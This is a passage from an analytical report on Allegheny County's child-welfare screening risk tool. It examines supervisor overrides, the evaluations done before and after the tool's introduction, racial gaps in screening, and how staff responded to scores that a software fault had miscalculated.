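### Older children and calls that did not sound like abuse

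The age condition matters because the county, explaining the overrides in 2019, said that many of the overridden referrals involved older children and that the allegations did not "feel like abuse/neglect" to screening staff. The model scored these children highly because they had long histories with child protection and other services.

The county took the hospital data as confirmation that these young people face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, and did not conclude that the scores were wrong. It was probably referring to figures that Vaithianathan and colleagues published in 2017. Among children aged 7 to 17 whose highest placement score was 20, 0.65 percent had been to the children's hospital for a self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03 percent of those whose highest score was 1. The relative difference is large, but such visits are rare even among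 children with the top score. Many of the injured children would also not have been flagged beforehand. The researchers found 111 cases in which a child treated for a self-inflicted injury had been referred in the previous two years, and the average placement score was 14.5, well below the cut-off of 18.

If the county's explanation is right, supervisors were singling out one kind of referral to override. It is harder to say whether they were correcting the flag, because a sixteen-year-old who is skipping school and harming herself may be in real danger without being a victim of neglect. In that case the flag is right about the risk, but the supervisor may also be right that a child-protection investigation is the wrong response. The county partly accepted this when it suggested finding ways to direct such teenagers to support outside the child-protection system.

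De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, make a related distinction between trusting a score and following it. A supervisor may believe a family's long-term risk is high and still close the referral because an investigator visited last month or the caller described nothing an investigation could address. A low concurrence rate is therefore poor evidence that staff distrust the model.

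The county did not publish the ages of the children on overridden referrals or the share of overrides that fit its explanation, so older children could account for most of the 39 in every 100 or for a modest part of them.

### What "additional" concurrence is measured against

The county concluded that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence." That conclusion depends on what supervisors would have done without the defaults, and the county did not state its baseline. As of April 2024, the stronger approach it was considering had not become a binding rule, and supervisors could still override the high-risk default.

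Staff screened in 61 percent of flagged referrals and 47 percent of high ones, the class just below the flag. Flagged families also had more alarming histories, so staff would have screened in more of them even if the software had set no default. In the researchers' historical data, flagged referrals led to a placement about two and a half times as often as high ones. Of the 14-point difference in screen-in rates, the rule accounts for two points if staff would have screened in 59 percent of flagged referrals without it, and all 14 if they would have screened in 47 percent, the same share as for high referrals.

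The two classes were not adjacent ranges of a single scale, because the high class also included referrals placed there by their re-referral score. Comparing referrals with placement scores of 17 and 18 would be much more informative, because the families' risk is almost the same and only those at 18 are screened in by default.

The first methodology report seems to offer another baseline. Before the score and the rule were introduced, staff screened in 75 percent of the referrals that the model would have flagged. That is higher than 61 percent, so it looks as if staff became less willing to investigate such families once the rule called for it. This would be odd, and it is credible only if the two groups of referrals are comparable.

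Including CPS referrals would inflate the 75 percent figure. Vaithianathan and colleagues drew their data from both legal classes, and their table does not show whether CPS referrals were left out. Most probably were, because the table's overall screen-in rate is 47 percent, very close to the 48 percent that the same report gives for GPS referrals alone between 2010 and 2016. The rate in the full data used for modelling was higher, at 54 percent (19,869 of 36,840 referrals), according to Chouldechova and colleagues. Even if CPS referrals made up a fifth of the flagged group, the rate for the remaining GPS referrals would be about 69 percent, still well above 61 percent.

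Other differences are more serious. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania required more people to report suspected maltreatment. Referrals rose, and the share that staff screened in was already falling before the county introduced the tool. The overall screen-in rate was 45.5 percent in the county's own comparison year, which began in December 2014, and 41.4 percent in the later two years.

The historical and live scores also came from different data. Researchers calculated the historical scores afterwards from complete records, while the live scores used whatever was in the system at the time of the call, and some live scores were wrong. Such errors put some lower-risk families in the flagged class and some higher-risk families in the low class, which brings the classes' screen-in rates closer together even if staff behave as before. The published rates fit that pattern, rising from 24 to 31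 percent for the low class and falling from 75 to 61 percent for the flagged class.

For these reasons, subtracting 61 from 75 does not measure the effect of the rule. The historical figures are more useful as a reason to be cautious about attributing the 14-point gap to the rule. Before staff had a score or a default, they screened in 75 percent of the flagged class and 49 percent of the high class, a 26-point gap that the rule could not have caused.

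### What 39 overrides in 100 can show

The county's figures show that supervisors don't generally approve flags automatically, since that would produce a concurrence rate of 100 percent. Some individual supervisors may still do so, because an average can hide large differences. If one supervisor overrides 4 flags in 100 and a colleague with the same caseload overrides 74, their average is 39. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines how the match between child-abuse hotline decisions and risk scores varies, including with workers' experience.

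Nor does the figure show whether supervisors overrode the right flags. Suppose that a flag is right if an investigation would end with the county opening a case. Of 100 flagged referrals, supervisors screened out 39 and sent 61 to investigators, who opened cases on 27 and closed the other 34. So 27 approved flags were right and 34 were wrong. Let k be the number of the 39 overridden referrals that would also have led to an open case. Then

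P(override | flag right) = k ÷ (27 + k)

P(override | flag wrong) = (39 − k) ÷ (73 − k)

Supervisors are picking out wrong flags if the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when k is 17 or less. The same published counts fit very different values of k:

| Overridden referrals that would have led to an open case (k) | Share of right flags overridden | Share of wrong flags overridden |
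|---|---|---|
| 5 of 39 | 16% | 50% |
| 17 of 39 | 39% | 39% |
| 30 of 39 | 53% | 21% |

In every row, supervisors override 39 flags and investigators open 27 cases. If k is 5, supervisors are correcting the tool with some skill. If k is 17, their overrides are no better than chance. If k is 30, they are doing harm, because they close the referrals that most need a visit and approve visits for the others.

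In each row, 34 families went through an investigation that ended without an open case, so even the most skilful supervisors left many wrong flags in place. Counting all of these flags as wrong is a harsh standard, since an investigation may be reasonable even if it finds no need for services, and the county may decline to open a case for reasons unrelated to danger.

Supervisors who override without regard to the score are not necessarily careless. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that call volumes are too high for a county to investigate every call. If a supervisor closes a flagged referral because investigators are overloaded, her decision counts as an override even though she is not responding to an error in the score.

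Some overrides may not have been responses to the flag. In late 2017, as staff left or went on medical leave and calls increased, the hotline stopped following its normal process. According to the county's 2019 answers, screeners sorted calls into three piles, from serious to probably not serious, before running the tool. Some calls in the last pile received high-risk scores, sometimes a week or two later. If supervisors then closed those referrals, the county would have counted them as overrides of a flag that no one had seen when staff first judged the call. Managers later restored the normal process and began to monitor it.

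### Why no one can observe the missing number

The value of k cannot be calculated from the counts because an override stops the investigation that would reveal it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. It also affected the model, because Chouldechova and colleagues could train and test their placement models only on the 46,503 of 76,964 child-referrals that staff had screened in.

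The overridden referrals might differ from investigated ones with the same scores, because supervisors chose which referrals to close after reading files and hearing about calls. Filling the gap by assuming that the two groups are alike would put k at about 17, but it would also assume that supervisors' choices reflected nothing beyond the score.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) notes a separate problem with outcomes for investigated referrals, which is that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the model is meant to predict. This affects case openings less than placements over two years, because the county decides whether to open a case at the end of the investigation. The miscalculated scores from the first year allow a test that avoids both problems.

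### Partial evidence about overridden referrals

A supervisor may override the rule after staff have visited the family. Staff sent about a tenth of GPS referrals for a field screen, which is a home visit before the screening decision, and 82 percent of those were sent because a child was under four. A supervisor who closes a flagged referral after such a visit knows much more than one who has only read the file. The county's evaluation summary gives these figures for GPS referrals in general and doesn't report how many overrides followed a visit.

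The most plentiful evidence on whether screen-outs were mistakes comes from later calls to the hotline. The Stanford University team that evaluated the tool for the county treated a new referral within two months of a screen-out as a sign that staff had missed a chance to help, and repeated the analysis with a six-month window. The rate of such referrals did not fall after the county introduced the tool, and it rose slightly for children aged four to six, who no longer received an automatic field screen. These results cover all screened-out children, most of whom had not been flagged, so they do not show whether the overrides were mistakes.

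A new referral is also a weak sign of danger. Before the tool existed, 53 percent of screened-out children were the subject of another referral within two years, while only 5 percent were placed. Neighbours may call again about the same harmless quarrel or never call about a child in serious danger, so the count of new referrals can be higher or lower than the number of wrong overrides.

Hospital records do not depend on anyone calling the hotline, but in the 2017 study only about a quarter of the children named in referrals had visited the children's hospital. The researchers also grouped those children by score, not by whether staff had screened them out. Vaithianathan and colleagues identified 21 children who were killed or critically injured more than 50 days after a referral. Staff had screened out 10 of those referrals, or 48 percent, close to the 52 percent of all GPS referrals they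 screened out in those years. The sample is tiny and predates the tool, but it gives no reason to assume that staff can recognise the worst cases from a call and a file.

The written reasons for overrides could show more about supervisors' thinking than any of these records. The county reviews them, but its 2018 and 2019 answers don't include a tally of the reasons or an assessment of whether they were sound. The April 2024 summary's account of overrides and the current web page don't include either one. The remark about older children is the closest thing to a published finding, and the county did not say whether it came from the reviews.

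Reading the reasons one at a time could also miss a pattern across a family's history. Chouldechova and colleagues report that when the county reviewed deaths and serious injuries, it found many families that staff had screened out repeatedly. Each decision was defensible on its own, but the whole history showed that the agency should have stepped in. A useful review would therefore have to consider all the overrides for a family together.

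The most direct way to estimate k would be to investigate a random sample of overridden referrals. Sampling one in ten would add about 110 investigations a year, enough to tell whether 30 percent or 45 percent of overridden referrals would have led to an open case. The county would be investigating families whom a supervisor had decided not to investigate, although its default rule would have sent an investigator to all of them.

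## Screening before and after the score and the rule were introduced

Overrides could be counted only after the rule began, so the counts cannot show which decisions the rule changed. Three studies compare referrals from before August 2016, when staff had no score, with later ones. The two that report results by score found that screening changed most for the families with the highest scores. The reason is harder to establish because the county made many other changes at the hotline in the same years.

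### The first version of the tool

The county contracted two Stanford University researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the original tool. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children on General Protective Services (GPS) referrals between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 between December 2016 and May 2018. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change into the months after it and measures how far the actual figures differ from the projection. They also ran regressions to adjust for differences between the children in the two periods.

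The projection matters because the screen-in rate was already falling before the tool was introduced, and the decline stopped after the launch. By the county's own counts, the rate was lower than in 2015, but it was higher than it would have been if the decline had continued. Whether it would have continued is quite uncertain, because the rate might have levelled off by 2017 without any tool, once the hotline had adjusted to the extra reports that followed the state's new reporting law.

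The effect was largest for Black children and for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Supervisors may have closed most referrals involving older children before the rule and somewhat fewer afterwards, which would explain why the effect was large for teenagers even though the county said many overrides involved older children.

The evaluators counted a screen-in as correct if the investigation led to further action, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within 60 days. The share of correct screen-ins rose after the launch, then lost part of that gain. The gain faded fastest for Black children and lasted better for White children and children under four. Staff may have paid more attention to the score while it was new, or the score may have lost influence because of the shortages of late 2017, when staff sorted calls before running the tool.

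The measure of accuracy is generous because it counts an investigation that found nothing as correct if a neighbour repeats the complaint seven weeks later. One of the two models in the first version predicted further referrals, so a tool that only steered investigators towards families who are often reported would have scored well on this measure.

The county also wanted screeners to treat similar families alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods. They found no significant change in how much the screeners differed from one another in screen-in rate or accuracy, either overall or in separate comparisons for each age group and race. Eleven people are too few to reveal a modest effect. But the result fits the high override rate of those years, because decisions on high-scoring families would have become nearly uniform if supervisors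 had approved every flag.

### The redesigned tool and the high-risk protocol

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covers the tool after its redesign. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince kept the same months of 2015 and 2016 as their baseline and compared them with the year beginning 27 October 2019. They treated referrals within 14 days of one another as a single episode, though more than 95 percent of episodes contained only one referral. They counted each child in each episode, which gave 31,379 GPS cases in the baseline period and 20,114 in the later year.

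To compare like with like, they scored the earlier families with the redesigned model. They also adjusted for the children's age, sex and race, for earlier referrals and for whether the family already had an open case. These are the adjusted screen-in rates, with the changes as published:

| What staff saw in 2019–2020 | 2015–2016 | 2019–2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
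| Number from 1 to 9 | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Number from 10 to 14 | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| Number of 15 or more | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |
| All | 46.6% | 48.3% | +1.8 |

The overall rate barely moved, but staff investigated fewer low-scoring families and many more of those under the high-risk protocol.

Families with a displayed number of 15 or more make the most useful comparison. Nearly all of them scored 15, 16 or 17, because a score of 18 or more triggers the protocol unless every child is over 16. Staff saw the number labelled "High", but the software set no default. Screen-ins did not rise for this group, although they should have if a high number were enough to make staff investigate. Screen-ins under the protocol rose by 22.6 points relative to these families.

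This is good evidence that decisions changed because of the rule, not because staff saw the score. However, families under the protocol scored up to 20, and seeing a 20 might have influenced staff more than seeing a 16, even without a default.

The baseline also weakens an earlier reason for doubting the rule's effect. The first methodology report found that, before the tool was introduced, staff screened in families in its top risk class 26 percentage points more often than those in the class below. In the evaluators' adjusted baseline figures, the gap between the two highest groups is only 3 points. The two estimates come from different models and different years, so neither disproves the other. But if the later one is more reliable, staff were not already singling out these families before the tool was introduced.

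In the unadjusted figures, staff screened in 82 percent of the children covered by the high-risk protocol, which implies an override rate of roughly 18 percent. That is less than half the 39 percent recorded under the old mandatory label, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because the evaluators counted children and the county counted referrals. The children covered by the protocol also included some from families with open cases, for whom a separate policy now required an investigation in most circumstances, so supervisors probably overrode a larger share of the flags on which they had a real choice.

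### Other changes at the hotline

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool from the policies that changed alongside it. Their account of those years includes the following:

| Date | What changed | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The county stopped automatic field screens for children aged four to six | Investigations may have replaced some of these visits |
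| September 2017 | Staff began a reduced investigation of new referrals on families with open cases, which they had usually closed | More screen-ins, with or without a score |
| 2018 | Data-entry specialists joined the hotline | More scores ready in time to influence decisions |
| November 2018 | The redesigned model and both protocols took effect | The main change the evaluators wanted to measure |
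| March 2019 | Investigations that reached day 60 no longer turned into open cases automatically | Fewer families accepted for services |
| July 2019 | Most new referrals on families with open cases began to receive a full investigation | More screen-ins, with or without a score |
| October 2019 | The county widened the low-risk protocol and dropped a field-screen rule for repeated referrals | Fewer screen-ins at low scores |
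| March 2020 | The pandemic closed schools and disrupted services | Fewer referrals, and different ones |

Without adjustment, the screen-in rate among children who met the high-risk criteria rose from 51 to 82 percent, an increase of 31 points. After adjustment, the increase was 21 points. Part of the 10-point difference probably comes from referrals of families with open cases, which staff used to close under one policy and later investigated under another.

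The November 2018 redesign adds another problem because the county changed the model, the label and the display at once. Overrides may have fallen because the new protocol felt firmer than the old label, because staff could no longer see a number, or because the new model flagged different families. The comparison with 2015 and 2016 avoids the third possibility, since the evaluators used the new model for both periods, but the other two remain possible.

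### What the additional investigations found

After adjustment, the share of GPS investigations in which the county accepted the family for services fell from 40 to 32 percent. Under the high-risk protocol, it fell from 48.5 to 38.7 percent. This may be because the rule sent investigators to families whom supervisors had been right to screen out.

A rough calculation from the adjusted rates shows why the cause of that fall matters. Of every 100 children who met the high-risk criteria, staff investigated about 56 before the tool and the county accepted about 27 for services. In 2019–2020 staff investigated 77 and the county accepted about 30. So 21 more investigations led to only 3 more acceptances, which would mean that supervisors had mostly been right about which referrals to close.

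But acceptance also fell by nearly a fifth, from 20.4 to 16.6 percent, among Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals, which by law must be investigated whatever their score. If acceptance among high-risk GPS families would have fallen by the same proportion without the tool, the original 56 investigations would have produced only about 22 acceptances, and the 21 additional investigations would account for about 8. More than a third of the additional investigations would then have found a family that needed services, close to the rate for the whole group. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

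The evaluators also followed children for 180 days. These are the adjusted shares of children with each later outcome:

| Within 180 days | After a screen-in, before → after | After a screen-out, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Another referral | 28.2% → 26.9% | 26.5% → 25.0% |
| Another referral that staff screened in | 18.7% → 22.5% | 17.7% → 14.9% |
| Another referral that led to services | 8.1% → 10.9% | 6.5% → 3.8% |

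Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince interpret this as better sorting because investigated families went on to have more serious referrals, and families whose referrals staff closed had fewer. However, the tool also scores the later referral. A family that reaches 18 once is likely to reach it again, in which case the default favours investigation both times. The figures for services are more persuasive, because investigators decide on services without seeing the score, and the equivalent figure after CPS referrals hardly changed.

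The share of GPS screen-ins followed by a removal within 180 days fell by a third, from 8.0 to 5.3 percent. The share for CPS referrals also fell by a third, so there is little reason to credit the tool for the decline.

The evaluation also includes figures on placements after overrides. In 2015–2016, staff closed 3,399 cases that would have met the high-risk criteria, and 7.1 percent of the children were in placement within 180 days. In 2019–2020, supervisors overrode the protocol in 928 cases, and 2.8 percent of the children, or about 26, were in placement within 180 days. If supervisors had chosen at random which flags to override, the rate should have stayed near 7 percent. A drop would be expected if they had kept the override for safer families.

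A general decline in removals explains little of this, because the unadjusted rate after high-scoring CPS referrals fell only from 9.2 to 8.2 percent. The policy on open cases could explain more. The earlier group included families the agency was already working with, whose children a court could remove through the existing case. By 2020, staff investigated most new referrals on such families. The pandemic also kept children away from teachers who might have reported them again. Too few removals followed a screen-out for the evaluators to adjust the figures fully, so the figures are encouraging but don't establish that supervisors override selectively.

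### The gap between Black and White families

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied whether the tool changed the difference in how staff treat Black and White families. They used 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, leaving out families with open cases. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as White if it involved a White child and no Black child.

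The analysis uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Before the tool was introduced, the screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black referrals than for White ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, the rate then fell by 4.0 points for Black referrals and 0.7 for White ones, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Subtracting one change from the other cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a staff shortage. The remaining difference is the tool's effect on the gap, provided that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

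Some of the original gap reflected differences in the referrals. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers, children and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points afterward. It shrank most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where it had been 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. The reduction in that group lasted, while the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned.

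The second Stanford evaluation supports the result for high scores. In its adjusted figures, screen-in rates under the high-risk protocol rose from 52 to 78 percent for White children and from 59 to 78 percent for Black children, which removed the gap. For families with displayed scores of 10 or more, the gap grew slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In both studies, therefore, the lasting change occurred in cases where the software sets the default.

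The evaluation's unadjusted gap, however, grew from about 7 points to more than 13, and the screen-in rate for Black children rose from 49 to 57 percent. The adjusted figures compare children in similar circumstances, but Black families more often meet the protocol's criteria, so a rule that treats similar families alike can still send investigators to a larger share of Black households. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the unadjusted gap narrowed, but they studied an earlier period and left out families with open cases.

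A smaller gap is also weak evidence that supervisors are checking the flags, because the gap among flagged families would disappear if supervisors approved every flag.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could add CPS referrals as a comparison, since staff investigated all of these before and after the launch. They subtracted the change in the Black-White removal gap among CPS referrals from the change among GPS referrals. This accounts for any wider effort to remove fewer Black children, as long as it affected both kinds of referral equally. By this measure, the gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with zero just inside the 95 percent margin of error, and the CPS data cover only 19 months before the launch. Without the CPS comparison, the estimate is 1.9 points and more precise.

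The researchers also found that screeners became more alike. The racial gap in screening, calculated for each of 29 screeners, varied much less after the launch. The first Stanford evaluation found no such convergence, even within each race group, but it followed only 11 screeners. Some of the 29 may have handled as few as 20 referrals in a period. If ten of those involved Black children and ten involved White children, a single different decision would change that screener's gap by 10 percentage points.

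Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the study's three authors, helped build the tool and still work with the county. They also disclose interests in a data-analysis consulting company. These ties are less of a concern for the finding on high-scoring families, because it agrees with the Stanford evaluation, than for the study's broader claim that the tool improved children's welfare.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* examines more than a million investigations in 121 counties and reports that adopting risk models reduced confirmed maltreatment findings among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among high-risk children. The study measures investigators' conclusions, so it does not show how hotline staff used the scores.

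### Missed dangers and needless investigations

The claim about welfare rests on counts of the two kinds of error. Rittenhouse and colleagues called a screen-out a false negative if any child on the referral entered foster care within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways: a screen-in after which no child entered foster care within six months, or one in which investigators confirmed no allegation. The rates below are shares of all GPS referrals:

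| Error | White, before → after | Black, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | 1.50% → 1.17% | 3.02% → 2.70% |
| False positive (no foster care) | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| False positive (no confirmed allegation) | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

Every rate fell. False negatives fell by 22 percent for White referrals and 11 percent for Black referrals, but the absolute drop was about 3 per 1,000 referrals in both groups. The third row deserves less weight because the tool's developers considered official findings in GPS cases too uninformative to be worth predicting.

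The totals combine different patterns at different scores. Among high-risk referrals, false negatives fell, but false positives by the foster-care definition rose. Any rule that sends more of these families to investigators will have that effect, because closing fewer referrals leaves fewer chances to miss a danger and more chances to investigate needlessly. This would happen even if supervisors approved flags without reading the file. The pattern is therefore evidence that the default worked, but not that anyone corrected the default.

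Among low- and medium-risk referrals, false positives fell while false negatives stayed about the same, meaning staff closed more referrals without missing more children who later entered foster care. No default applied to most of these families in the years studied, so the displayed score may have helped staff recognise referrals they could safely close. But the screen-in rate was already falling before the tool was introduced, and a continued decline would also have reduced false positives.

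Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably made both groups better off. For high-risk families, that conclusion rests partly on their view that an investigation can help even if the child is not removed from the home. A before-and-after comparison of placements cannot test that view.

### The number, the default or the written reason

None of the before-and-after studies can separate the effects of the high-risk label, the default and the written reason. Comparing referrals just above and just below the cut-off can at least separate the effect of the rule as a whole from that of the score.

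If screen-ins rise gradually with the score and then jump at 18, the rule must have caused the jump, because nothing else about the families changes so abruptly between 17 and 18. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, uses families from the same months, so the pandemic and the county's other policies affect both sides of the cut-off equally.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) used this design to study children's health. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care than those just below it. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, which the researchers take as a sign that investigations uncover crime in the home. The researchers attribute the better health to the investigation, not to removals or jailing.

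The threshold can affect injuries in this way only if it changes whom staff investigate, so the result implies a jump in screen-ins. The second Stanford evaluation gives a rough idea of its size. In 2019–2020, adjusted screen-in rates were 77 percent under the protocol and 52 percent for families with displayed scores of 15 or more. Three points of that gap existed before the tool was introduced, which leaves about 23 points. The jump between 17 and 18 alone may be smaller, because the protocol also covers scores of 19 and 20.

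The health results also bear on whether supervisors would have made better decisions without the rule. The comparison depends on children whom staff investigated only because the score reached 18. With a 17, a supervisor would have closed the referral. If investigations reduced injuries among these children, closing some of those referrals would have been a mistake, and the default prevented it. Parents who feared another report might instead have avoided taking an injured child to a doctor, but the rise in preventive care makes that less likely. The result does not cover flags that supervisors still override, and two months is a short time to judge the effect on a family. According to Independent Women's *Ignore progressives child welfare probes work* (2025), an opinion article in favour of investigations, the research team included staff from the county's own department.

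The default and the requirement to give a written reason both begin at a score of 18, so a jump at that cut-off combines their effects. The low-risk protocol offers an imperfect comparison, since it sets a default but makes it easier for staff to disagree. Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in 31 percent of the children who would have come under that protocol. In 2019–2020 they screened in 19 percent, despite the default of screening them out. Among children who met the high-risk criteria, the share screened out fell much further, from 49 to 18 percent.

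The requirement to write a reason may account for some of that difference. But staff already closed most low-risk referrals before closing them became the default, so the low-risk protocol could change fewer decisions. Fear of blame may also make supervisors more willing to accept a default to investigate than a default to close a referral.

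## What staff did when the score was wrong

For about two and a half years after the launch in August 2016, the software miscalculated many of the scores that staff saw. Researchers later worked out the correct scores, so they could compare wrong flags with right ones without waiting to see what happened to the families. This comparison is the most direct test of rubber-stamping from the county's experience, because a supervisor who approved every recommendation on the screen would treat wrong and right flags alike.

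### A fault that turned records into zeros

De-Arteaga and colleagues trace the main errors to database queries that returned a zero where the county held a record. The model could therefore score a family with three earlier referrals as if it had none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described a likely cause in its 2019 answers. Parts of the software searched the tables that store information after staff finish entering it, but during a call the information was still in temporary tables. The county did not explicitly connect this mistake to the wrong scores, but the mistake would produce the same kind of zeros.

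A missing record usually lowered a family's score, but it could also raise it, because some records reduced the score. For example, the county reported that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families.

According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until 1 February 2019, about two months after the county introduced the redesigned tool, and call screeners did not know about it. Researchers had checked the software just before the launch, but only by scoring people in historical data, which would probably have missed a fault that affected only information still being entered. The original design also called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, and saved too few intermediate steps for analysts to trace a wrong result easily.

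After the county found the fault, researchers could compare the score staff saw on the screen with the correct score, recalculated from corrected data.

### Many small errors and many missing flags

In a 2022 re-analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted the scoring errors for 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those that staff had to investigate by law or that involved families already under investigation. They found that the score shown to staff was right for only 22 percent of referrals, too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent. Only a tenth of the scores were off by more than five points.

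A small error was enough to remove a flag if it moved the placement score from 18 to 17. The same counts can be arranged by whether staff saw a flag and whether they should have:

| | Staff saw a flag | Staff saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| The correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| The correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had a flag did not get one, while only about 4 percent of the flags that staff saw were wrong. In 276 of the 1,958 cases with a missing flag, the score on the screen was no lower than it should have been, because the re-referral score, which could not trigger a flag, kept it from dropping when the placement score fell below 18.

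The missing flags also mean that supervisors used the override less often than the intended flagging rate would suggest. The software should have flagged about a quarter of these referrals but flagged fewer than a tenth. Cheng and Chouldechova found 1,494 flagged referrals between December 2016 and July 2018, of which staff screened in 63 percent. That works out at about one override a day. Assuming that the software flagged 24 percent of referrals would give an estimate of three a day.

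### Whether staff used the score at all

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether decisions had changed after the launch, because a score can't mislead people who ignore it. They compared referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with those from August 2016 to December 2017. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent, but staff screened in different families. The screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals whose correct score called for a flag, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

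The 2022 re-analysis gives higher rates but a similar change. Screen-ins rose from 65 to 77 percent where the correct score called for a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent elsewhere. The researchers attribute the change to the tool, partly because decisions had followed much the same pattern in 2015 and early 2016. The county stopped automatic home visits for children aged four to six in the month the tool launched, although the 2020 paper says county policies did not appear to change around then. Ending those visits would not alone explain a rise concentrated among the highest scores.

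Staff saw no flag on most referrals for families who should have been flagged, so the rule can't have caused most of the large increase in screen-ins for these families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the scores staff saw were usually still high enough to worry them, and that the tool may have made them pay more attention to family histories in general. The later Stanford evaluation suggests otherwise, since screen-ins under the redesigned tool rose only for families under the high-risk protocol. The score may have mattered more in the early years, when staff saw it on flagged referrals too.

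### Scores that were too low

Staff screened in referrals more often when the shown score was too low. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the 2020 paper reports that staff screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. If staff had followed the shown score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators, who did not see the score, then opened cases on more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, and on 15 percent of the others.

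When the correct score called for a flag, staff were about equally likely to screen in the referral regardless of the score they saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

This is strong evidence that staff did not blindly follow the score, but it does not show that anyone noticed a mistake. A screener who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, because she would judge the family from the file and the call. The change in decisions after the launch suggests that staff did use the tool, but they may have used it mainly when they were undecided after their own reading of the case.

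Part of staff's apparent skill may also come from differences between the families. In their re-analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. The odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low as when it was right. A score that was too low can't plausibly have made staff keener to investigate, so these families must have looked more worrying for reasons that even the correct score missed.

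A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no records, so the fault mostly affected families with records. The researchers confirmed that the errors were not random by training two models to predict them from other case data, with moderate success. They therefore treat their results as better at ruling out automation bias than at proving it.

Another problem is that the correct scores were recalculated from finished records, not from what was in the system during the call. If an investigator found that a different adult had harmed the child, staff might update the record and the recalculated score might rise. The original score would then look too low partly because staff had screened the referral in. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that changes in people's roles were unlikely to affect scores much. If they are wrong, some of the apparent good judgment reflects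 information added after the screening decision.

### Flags that should not have appeared

Referrals flagged by mistake provide the closest test of the override. The 2020 paper reports that supervisors overrode 43 percent of these flags, compared with 34 percent of all flags, a difference in the direction one would hope for.

However, this finding rests on very few cases. If the 57 percent refers to roughly the 41 wrongly flagged referrals counted in the re-analysis, supervisors overrode about 18 of them, compared with the 14 they would have overridden at the ordinary rate. A difference of four decisions could easily be due to chance.

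The re-analysis also compared the wrongly flagged referrals with similar ones that had no flag. The odds of a screen-in were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag. When staff investigated the wrongly flagged families, they were less likely to offer services or reopen a case than in comparable investigations. The researchers took this pattern as a hint of automation bias, although neither result met their strict standard for statistical significance.

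Both comparisons can be right. To combine them roughly, suppose that staff investigate 57 of 100 families whom the software flags by mistake, but would have investigated only 36 of them without a flag. Supervisors have overridden 43 of the wrong flags, a higher rate than usual, but the flags have still led to 21 investigations that would not otherwise have happened. Whether the flag caused the visit matters more to a family than whether supervisors reject wrong flags slightly more often than right ones.

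Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar imbalance across all referrals. Among referrals with the same displayed score, and after adjusting for other features of the case, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low than if it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. The researchers suggest that staff may care more about not missing a danger, or may find it harder to recognise scores that are too high. The comparison does not account for the size of the error, so the imbalance could also arise if scores that were too low tended to be further from the correct score.

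Among flagged referrals, the evidence that staff adjusted for errors is weaker still. When senior screeners handled the referral, the screen-in rate appeared 25 percentage points higher if the shown score was too low than if it was right. The gap shrank to about 5 percentage points once Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for month and supervisor. Above the cut-off, the exact score shown also made little difference, so a family with a score of 20 was not clearly more likely to get a visit than a similar family with an 18.

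De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a different imbalance among Maryland judges who received wrongly calculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People evidently don't always correct a faulty tool towards caution.

### How staff could notice without being told

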